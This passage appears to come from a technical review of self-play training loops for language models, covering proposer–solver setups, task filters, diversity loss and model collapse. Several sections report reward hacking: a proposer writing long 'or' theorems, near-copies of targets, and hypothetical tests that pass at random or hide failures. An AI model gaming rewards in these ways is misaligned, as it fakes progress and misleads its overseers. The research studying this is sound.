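Bailey and colleagues counted the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, and fitted a curve to estimate where that share would end up:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share proved after *C* attempts and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *C*mid is the number of attempts at which the loop has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how sharply the curve bends. As *C* grows, the term (*C*mid/*C*)^*B* shrinks to zero and *R* approaches the asymptote *A*, which is therefore an estimate of the loop's ceiling. For example, if *R*₀ is 47%, *A* is 67%, *C*mid is one million and *B* is 1, the share is 57% after one million attempts, 62% after three million and 65% after nine million.

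The fitted asymptote for SGS was 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, and SGS passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds. In eight million attempts, SGS solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline had failed to solve in about four million. This comparison favors SGS, because it had twice as many attempts and the problems were chosen because the baseline had failed on them, but SGS made steady progress on them from the beginning.

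After 6.3 million attempts, SGS had also proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four tries at each. But SGS had made over 470 times as many attempts as the large model, which made about 13,300, and it had trained on the target theorems along the way. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed list with enough practice, but not that the small model is the better prover.

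The curve fitted to SGS's results still levels off at 67.1% of targets proved, which would leave about 1,100 unproved however long the loop ran. Some of these may be impossible to prove, because software can introduce errors when it translates people's problems into Lean, and the researchers removed only the problems that a model judged unprovable.

### Without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide score from the reward, the proposer wrote far more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets. The new theorems changed after about four million attempts. Over 80% came to have conclusions made of clauses joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. For one target involving the lengths of several sides, the full loop wrote a related theorem that assumed an order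 for the lengths, a step towards proving the target case by case. Without the guide, the proposer turned the same target into a convoluted set of alternatives.

A statement of the form "P or Q or R" is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver only has to find one part it can prove. Adding or changing clauses probably gave the proposer an easy way to adjust how often the solver succeeded without adding new mathematics. This is reward hacking by the proposer. Checking the proofs in Lean can't reveal it, because the proofs are correct. A reward based on the solver's success rate can't reveal it either, because that rate is in the range that earns a high reward.

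The fitted asymptote was 65.5% without the guide, 1.6 points lower than with it. To test how stable the fits were, Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve 100 times, each time to a random half of its data points, and the asymptote varied by 1.1% (one standard deviation). Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the asymptote by 1.6%, as much as removing the guide did. Neither check measures variation between training runs. The measured share of proved targets is better evidence for the guide, because it was higher with the guide throughout the run. The benefit looks real but small over this length of training, although it might grow in a longer run if the problems kept getting worse.

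### Without the targets, or without a trained proposer

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. In one run, the proposer didn't see them and was asked every time for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This run also had no guide, but another run that lacked only the guide clearly beat reinforcement learning. *GASP* (2026) reports a similar benefit in programming, where building problems around hard real questions raised pass@20 by 2.5% over a loop without them.

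Freezing the proposer keeps training from corrupting it, but also limits the kinds of problem it can write. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, used a fixed model to write its practice problems. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer, the supply of useful problems shrank from round to round as the solver mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write. Once those run out, the loop is just reinforcement learning on the targets. Over the whole run, the frozen proposer did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than the proposer trained without a guide, even though the trained one drifted into long "or" statements.

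### When the solver stops varying

The solver's training method can also make the proposer fail. Bailey and colleagues tried SGS with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, scores each attempt against the others in its group. The solver soon underwent entropy collapse, meaning it gave nearly the same answer on every attempt. Eight nearly identical proofs tend to pass or fail together, so *s* was usually 0 or 1. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it had almost no reward to learn from. The loop reached essentially the same asymptote as CISPO without a proposer.

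With the training method from the main experiment, the solver's entropy stayed stable and the proposer learned to write problems with a range of success rates. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the new problems themselves help keep the solver's answers varied, which would mean each role depends on the other. They think CISPO could still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

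### The people behind the guide

People shaped the guide considerably, although the loop's name suggests that the model guides itself. During a long trial run, the researchers checked the generated problems for flaws and changed the guide's instructions to mark flawed problems down. Under the final instructions, conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses get the worst complexity marks, which reduce the reward to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a rule against a known shortcut for 200 rounds. It is less clear whether the model would recognise a shortcut that nobody had anticipated. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide will not be enough for the most difficult problems.

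The targets came mostly from a collection of problems written by people. Two other provers helped remove easy or false theorems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini removed more that it judged impossible to prove. The guide had answered in the right format only 54.7% of the time before it was taught to do so with 2,048 examples written by another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. None of these models supplied proofs for the solver to learn from, and Lean did all the checking during the rounds.

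### A different reward and a different shortcut

*CompassPlay* (2026) starts from the observation that two equally difficult problems can differ greatly in what they teach, and tries to reward teaching value directly. For each new problem, it calculates how training on a correct solution would change the solver's parameters, and compares this with the change from training on a reference solution. The reward is the cosine between the two changes, the measure Wilson and colleagues used to compare faulty and true scores. A high cosine means practising the new problem should also make the solver better at the reference problem.

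The researchers tested this on the same 3,323 theorems with the same 7B model. In this test, the proposer read a target theorem the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The proposer could easily match the proof by copying the target. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies of the theorem the proposer had just read. A separate check found that many differed only in the names of the theorem and its variables.

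Copying fell below 0.5% when the reward was multiplied by a measure of how much the problem's wording differed from the target's. After 150 rounds, this version had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 when the reward depended only on difficulty, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. The lead of 21 theorems is slight, and both it and the time saving come from one run of each method. Rewarding different wording alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so novelty can't replace a measure of usefulness.

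In a programming version, the proposer never saw the reference problems, and the researchers needed no penalty for copying. *CompassPlay* scored 1.5 points higher in programming than the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, and about 2.7 points higher in mathematics. With equal computing time, it led by about 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. Another run in the same experiment rewarded only the solver's performance. It scored 48.0 in mathematics, against 47.7 with the difficulty reward, but in programming the difficulty reward raised the score by about two points.

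### Why the game is not like Go

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that AlphaGo Zero's success does not mean more self-play will always strengthen a system made of a proposer and a solver. In their own loop, one 32-billion-parameter model alternated between putting bugs into real software and repairing them. Its score rose by 10.4 points on one set of real programming tasks and 7.8 on another, and the loop outperformed training on problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. They are concerned about what a more capable proposer could do with the same reward.

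If a bug is valid and the solver repairs it in a share *s* of eight attempts, the proposer earns 1 − 1.8*s*. It loses 0.8 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and 1 if the bug is invalid. For a valid bug that the solver can repair with probability *p*, the average reward works out as

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

The last term accounts for very hard bugs, on which all eight attempts often fail. The average reward is −0.28 at a *p* of 0.05 and 0.09 at a *p* of 0.5. It peaks at about 0.37, when *p* is roughly one quarter. The proposer therefore gets the most reward by keeping the solver at a fixed, low success rate, and the reward does not require the solver to improve.

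A proposer that can control the tests can do this whatever the solver does, by writing a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant challenger. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't prevent it, because the test can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find the failure.

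A "tunnel-vision" challenger needs much less freedom. It finds one feature that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it, for example by making the numbers in multiplication problems longer. It can also chain problems together so that the solver must get all of them right. If the solver is right 80% of the time on each link, it has a 26% chance of solving a chain of six. When practice raises its accuracy to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the chance back to about 25%, and at 95% a chain of 26 does the same. The challenger keeps earning nearly the maximum reward while the solver keeps practicing a single skill. The long "or" statements in SGS resemble this strategy, although the proposer there stumbled on it through training and didn't need to understand the game.

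In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player that finds a weakness in its opponent gives that opponent a reason to fix it. The rules are also fixed, so neither player can win by changing what counts as a win. In a loop with a proposer, by contrast, one player writes the task that the other has to perform, and both can settle into earning steady rewards without getting better at anything people care about.

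Making the rewards zero-sum does not solve the problem. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a proposer of general instructions for lowering the solver's score. In some of their experiments, the exchange eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". An instruction can defeat a solver by being impossible or meaningless, whereas a move that beats a strong Go player has to be a good one. With one scoring model, the solver also took a shortcut by answering most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues added a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They say training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but the final win rates against the original model were almost the same with the quality score (40.6%) as without it (40.1%).

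Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems that any prover of a given type finds about equally hard. If the network is well enough connected, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially when the proposer moves at random from each theorem to its neighbours. But those theorems could all be closely related, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows, a number that is larger when its knowledge is spread out. In *OpenSIR* (2025), removing the reward for variety reduced the number of concepts covered by the proposer's problems from 5,914 to 3,328 and lowered the solver's mathematics score by 2.73 points.

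Wei and colleagues recommend basing the proposer's problems on large amounts of real material and limiting how far training moves the proposer from its original instructions. But the proposer still has to change, because the frozen proposer in SGS failed, and in Wei and colleagues' own experiments a solver trained only on a fixed stock of earlier bugs did worse than one facing new ones. The proposer may not need a reward for difficulty to keep up with the solver. When they rewarded it only for producing valid bugs, the results were almost as good. It shared its parameters with the solver, so its bugs kept changing as the solver learned, and it had no incentive to hold the solver's success rate down. However, those runs lasted 150 training steps, so they may have been too short to reveal a shortcut that develops as slowly as the "or" statements in SGS, which took over only after about four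 million attempts.

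## Why the filter on training data decides whether a loop survives

The proposers that went wrong in Lean still wrote theorems with correct proofs, but a model can also write a task that has no right answer. Some loops therefore run code to test each task before the solver trains on it. This filter is separate from the reward, which scores the solver's answers to the tasks that pass. Much of the work on unstable loops has tried to improve the reward, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the filter can matter more.

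### Programs as problems

In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it writes a program, the solver sees only half of the examples, and the program has to work on the other half too.

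The filter rejects programs that fail to run, return nothing, use packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs on two runs. Comparing two runs is a weak test for randomness. A program that randomly picks one of two outputs passes half the time if they are equally likely, and 82% of the time if one of them appears on 90% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues trained the programming version of Qwen2.5-7B this way. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, even though the loop set no mathematics problems. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in their comparison, which had trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

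The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8, about the level that ordinary training had already reached, since Alibaba's own assistant-trained version of the model scores 46.7. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points. Showing it earlier tasks and asking for something different mattered more, and removing this step lowered the average by 3.0 points.

### Tests for the tests

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a shop's order database. Its tasks are harder to check because someone has to write a test for each one. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explore the tools and then write an instruction, a test function, an example solution and three failed attempts. The filter keeps a task only if the solution passes the test and all three failed attempts fail.

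When the model wrote only an instruction and a test, 47.7% of the tests ran. Requiring a working example solution reduced the share of usable tasks to 9.5%, and adding the failed attempts reduced it to 5.2%. One of the researchers then inspected 50 attempts at tasks from each version. Requiring example solutions had removed many impossible tasks, but overly lenient tests had become more common.

This happens because a lenient test accepts almost any example solution. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks have tests that accept everything. If 95 tasks pass the filter, they include those 20, whose share rises from 2% to 21%. Checking the tests against failed attempts removes these tasks, because a test that accepts everything also accepts a failure. In the inspected sample, no wrongly rewarded attempts remained, but many tasks were still impossible because the instruction left something out, such as which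 order the customer wanted to return.

Training on the filtered tasks raised the model's average success rate in four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged the results itself, reached 12.9%. More than half of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. The model that wrote the tasks stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether further rounds would help. The filter also didn't always keep training stable. On calculation tasks, reinforcement learning reached 43.2% success, but a poorly tuned GRPO run suddenly dropped to zero.

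*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a written test. The proposer carries out its own task, and the loop saves the result to compare with the solver's. The filter rejects a task if it names an application or object that was absent from the proposer's attempt. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 59.67% of the time, compared with 51.93% for the self-challenging method and 62.65% after training on human-written tasks.

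### Seven combinations of reward and filter

None of these results separates the effect of the filter from that of the reward. Pu and colleagues separated them in *Survive or Collapse* by varying each independently. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on one of Absolute Zero's tasks, predicting what a Python program prints. With the filter on, a program entered the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, anything in a readable format was admitted.

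Under a grounded reward, the solver scored 1 for matching the interpreter's output. Under a self-consistency reward, each answer's score was the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed with it. The proposer got a higher reward when the solver did badly, measured against either the interpreter's output or an output the proposer had supplied.

A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) is 7 when x is 3 and y is 2. The model had not seen the language in pretraining, and every valid expression has exactly one result. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

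| Proposer measured against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
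| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. The choice of reward made only a four-point difference when the filter was on.

### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement can get a perfect score by settling on a stock answer, as in the runs with majority votes. Without the filter, this took about 200 steps in Python and left the agreement score close to 1 and true accuracy close to zero. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on wrong answers, bad tasks got higher scores than sound ones, so low scores did not limit their influence on training. This is probably because a program with no definite output gives the solver nothing to work out, which makes a stock answer the easiest way to agree.

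The solvers with a grounded reward also collapsed in Python, even though they could not gain from agreement. Their proposers wrote programs whose output depends on details that can change between runs, such as the order in which Python prints an unordered set of words. The interpreter's output is then only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that follows the program correctly may still score zero. As these programs filled the training data, the reward stopped providing useful information.

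Nobody can write such a program in the artificial language, so the solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting level there, even without the filter. That test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about four points. This is precise enough to show that these solvers avoided a collapse, but not whether the filter would have helped them learn.

An uninformative reward explains why a solver stops learning, but not why its accuracy in Python fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The proposer's reward may have contributed. Pu and colleagues' formula gives the proposer the full reward for a task that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task. All the runs without a filter rewarded the proposer in the first way, so they do not show whether withholding the reward for these tasks could have prevented the collapse.

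### When the proposer has access to the truth

Among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the run whose proposer used true outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer, right or wrong.

The reward formulas suggest a further reason. If all 16 answers agree on the same wrong output, the solver gets full marks for agreement and the proposer gets full marks because the solver is wrong. A proposer that relies on its own claims finds these confident mistakes less reliably, because its claims may be wrong too.

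With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67, so access to the truth did no harm. The final scores in the artificial language also run counter to the paradox, since the proposer that used true outputs scored 0.38 and the one that used its own claims scored 0.18. The evidence for the paradox is mainly the difference in speed between two Python runs.

### Letting some invalid tasks through

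Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a fixed share of the invalid Python programs. They rewarded the solver for agreement, and the proposer relied on its own claims. Admitting 5% of the invalid programs widened the gap between the agreement score and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% of the invalid programs got through, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

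A broader average, which included easier and different kinds of problems, hid this collapse. With no leak, the average rose from 0.313 to 0.619. With a 40% leak it reached only 0.329, which would still have looked like a small improvement to anyone comparing the model with its starting point. It fell below the starting value only at a 70% leak.

These percentages are shares of the invalid programs, not of the training data. If half of all proposals are invalid, a 5% leak means that about 5% of the admitted programs are invalid. If nine in ten proposals are invalid, the same leak means that about 31% of the admitted programs are invalid. The share of invalid programs in the training data can therefore rise when the proposer gets worse, even if the filter doesn't change.

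The exact thresholds are uncertain. In a follow-up run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the run that stayed strict. Yet in the main experiment, a 5% leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance differences between runs may be large.

### Why fixed problem sets tolerate more noise

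Training on a fixed set of problems seems to tolerate wrong labels much better. Pu and colleagues cite a result that training keeps most of its usual gains with up to 15% of labels wrong. The revised version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B stayed within one point of its normal score on Python problems at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The paper cautions that this does not establish a general threshold.

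The type of noise explains much of this tolerance. For a randomly chosen share *p* of problems, the researchers reversed the test results of every answer in the group. This exactly reverses the advantages for those problems, so the average training signal shrinks to 1 − 2*p* times its normal size, or 70% when *p* is 15%. They also drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, which let the errors average out. Other errors did more damage. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854. Using a four-billion-parameter judge model lowered it to 0.704, while a 30-billion-parameter judge gave 0.871.

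Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

The threshold in *Rate or Fate?*, where a verifier does no better than chance, is the point at which *J* is zero:

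*J* = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A verifier's *J* is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, so a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. As long as *J* is above zero, noise slows learning but does not change the final result. Pu and colleagues apply the same measure to their filter, which admits every valid program and some invalid ones. When the filter admitted 40% of invalid programs, its *J* was 0.6, yet the model collapsed, so they conclude that a self-improvement loop needs a much higher *J*.

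That comparison is loose, because *J* in *Rate or Fate?* describes how a verifier grades answers, whereas the filter selects tasks. The solver in the leak experiment was rewarded for agreement and no verifier graded its answers, so the collapse does not contradict the theory. A clearer difference is that the share of faulty problems stays the same in a fixed set but can grow in a loop.

### How far one small model supports the general claim

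Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep a loop stable and that no reward is enough without one. Their evidence comes from one four-billion-parameter model and two narrow tasks, in runs of at most 700 steps. Other experiments support the view that checking matters but contradict both conclusions as general rules.

The runs on DAPO by Shafayat and colleagues count against the first half. Those competition problems had known answers, so a check for validity would have removed few of them, but training on agreement still collapsed after 400 to 600 steps. Predicting the output of short programs may be safer because the solver's most common answer is more often right. The filtered runs may also have been too short to show a slower collapse.

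A poorly designed reward can also cause trouble even when the tasks are sound. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a physics simulator supplied the true results, and the model earned partial credit for coming close. On one type of problem, its average reward was 0.373 even though it never gave an exactly correct answer in 100 rounds. On others, it learned to make safe guesses, such as a starting speed of zero or the middle value on a list.

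*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the second half of the claim fails. A three-billion-parameter model wrote specifications for Rust programs, and a formal verifier checked whether each solution met its specification for every possible input. Training on all solutions instead of only the verified ones cut accuracy on the main test from 65.6% to 31.8%. That was still above the 24.1% scored by a method that only prompted a model, so the loop did not collapse. One reason may be that every round restarted training from the original model, which kept errors from accumulating in the parameters.

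Removing the filter on specifications while keeping the check on solutions only wasted computation, because no solution to an invalid specification can pass the verifier and enter the training data. A loop therefore needs a filter on tasks when answers to faulty tasks can still earn a reward, as they could in the Python experiment.

A strict filter can do harm if the check is unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* cites a software tool whose accepted answers were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Weighting votes by the tool's verdicts improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

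The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also goes beyond the evidence when it presents as a general rule that loops collapse by default if either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails. In the Python experiment, the filtered runs survived even though the reward had no access to the truth. The result supports the narrower rule of removing tasks without a definite answer before training, particularly if the proposer also learns from the solver's results.

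### Survival without further progress

A filter can only remove tasks, so it can't supply the new ones that a loop needs to keep improving. In the filtered Python run with grounded rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old ones, then stagnated. With the strictest filter, only 0.7% of the 128 proposals per step qualified late in training, which is about one new task per step.

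Relaxing the filter did not raise this ceiling. The share of qualifying proposals stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to difficulty, because few of the valid new programs were at a useful level for the solver. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more broadly that loops stagnate when they stop adding information the model can learn from, and that better rewards alone don't solve the problem.

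Wilf and colleagues found that the supply of problems can greatly affect accuracy when the verifier stays the same. Increasing the number of new specifications from 4,000 to 32,000 per round raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading a fixed total of 1,000 specifications over five rounds instead of one raised it from 21.0% to 42.3%, because the proposer could adapt to what the solver had learned between rounds.

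A filter may also remove useful tasks along with faulty ones and so limit how much a model can improve. In the self-challenging experiment, filtering narrowed the range of difficulty among tasks written by Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it among tasks written by the 70-billion-parameter version. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the filter mainly removes the poor tasks that weaker models write, though it still left the smaller model with a narrower set of problems to learn from.

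## How repeated rounds use up variety and new information

A loop can stall even when its training data contains no faulty tasks, because each round changes the data the next round learns from. With each round, the solver gives its usual answers more often and its rare ones less often. Benchmark accuracy can keep rising while this happens.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%. Given 256 attempts, it almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 56%.

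### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) use the term "self-improvement reversal" for accuracy gains that come with losses elsewhere. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters for five rounds on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming, using answer keys to tell right answers from wrong. One method fine-tuned the model on its right answers, another applied DPO to pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 11 points to 72.8%.

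They then collected the test problems that Mistral-7B failed after round one but solved in a later round. The round-one model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts, so later rounds had mostly made the model produce solutions it could already find more often. The test somewhat overstates this, because problems that switch from wrong to right are likely to be ones the earlier model had nearly solved. Also, on a multiple-choice test with five options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time.

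Variety fell with all three methods. Over the rounds, the 50 answers sampled for each problem became more similar in wording and meaning, and in mathematics they used fewer different equations. This was true of both right and wrong answers.

The effect on unfamiliar problems was mixed. After training on GSM8K, models from the fine-tuning and alternating methods got worse at algebra problems from MATH. DPO improved overall accuracy on them but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which models get better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, but the relative gap can also widen when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the relative gap grows from 75% to 80%.

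### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

The same question arises for reinforcement learning with true answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training, giving both versions many attempts at each problem. The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

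| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The early loss also depended on the algorithm, since three of the six tested had a pass@256 slightly above the original model's at the first checkpoint. The narrowing therefore results mainly from prolonged training, which a loop with many rounds also involves.

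The trained models solved few problems that their base models could not. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model could solve. In a sample of programming tasks, another solved 20, only one of which its base model could not. The base models don't seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. When the researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, they found valid reasoning for 24.

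Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how rare solutions can disappear. If a model finds the right solution on 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Training on other problems still changes the shared parameters, which may make the rare solution even less likely before any update has reinforced it. Sampling more randomly afterwards doesn't fully undo the damage. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one (large *k*).

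A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Its method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But each of the method's three rounds began by fine-tuning the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends the range. Cai and colleagues also cite more favourable results without a teacher, including a study in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve.

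In principle, making existing steps more reliable can also let a model find new solutions. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten on 0.1% of attempts, and has only a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds on 35% of single attempts. So "only sharpening" can still produce a large practical gain. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, any such gains were eventually smaller than the losses.

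A falling pass@256 matters more in a loop than in a single training run, because later rounds can't reinforce solutions the model no longer generates.

### Model collapse

Research on model collapse began with a simpler procedure, in which each model learns from text written by the previous one. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when generated data replaces real data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, can avoid collapse.

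Suppose a fact appears in 1% of sentences, and each model learns from 100 sentences that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact, in which case it is missing from the next model's training data and that model can't pass it on. If the original sentences stay in the training set, the fact stays too, although after ten more batches of the same size the originals make up only one eleventh of the data. Many self-improvement loops fall between these cases. Lee and colleagues kept the original examples in their addition loop, while R-Zero trained on new problems each round but started from the previous round's model.

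In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether collapse also occurs in capable models. In each of three rounds, an OLMo-2 model wrote a billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, then continued pretraining on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

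| Model | Real tokens at the start | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell under all six conditions, by at most 2.2 points in total. It fell in every round except one, in which the 7B model trained only on generated texts that were moderately predictable to it and stayed at 59.9. The models also ended up worse at predicting the original pretraining text, although the 13B model without a prompt improved after round one before getting worse. Training the 7B model on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised its average to 60.6, so the settings did not cause the decline.

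Lost variety may not be the main cause of the decline in quality here. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the scores, even though quality fell. For the 7B model without a prompt, GPT-4o rated real text above generated text in 86% of comparisons in round one and 98% in round three. But the researchers measured variety by the average similarity between texts, which would barely change if a few rare facts were lost.

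They conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on pipelines in which people "inject external intelligence". Their results show that further training on a model's own unselected text isn't enough. But Song and colleagues found that models could do the selecting themselves, improving their answers by using their own judgements to filter them. People had still chosen the problems and designed the filter.

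### Denoising and forgetting

Repeated training can remove errors as well as knowledge, which would explain why early rounds help and later ones hurt. Wu, Yang and Sun prove in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) that this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. The first model learns its weights from noisy labels. Each later model is trained on fresh inputs labeled with the previous model's predictions, using the smallest weights that fit them. Because there are more features than examples, these predictions contain only part of the information in the previous model's weights, and the new model loses the rest.

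The noise disappears faster than the true pattern if the pattern lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and the variance of the inputs is 24 times as large in that direction as in any other. Each round then halves the error inherited from the noisy labels but keeps 24/25, or 96%, of the pattern. For a pattern of strength 1, the error from forgetting after round *t* is

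24 × (1 − 0.96^(*t*+1))²

With a noise variance of 4, the paper's formulas give the following errors. The noise column includes a small new error that each round adds.

| Round | Error from noise | Error from forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
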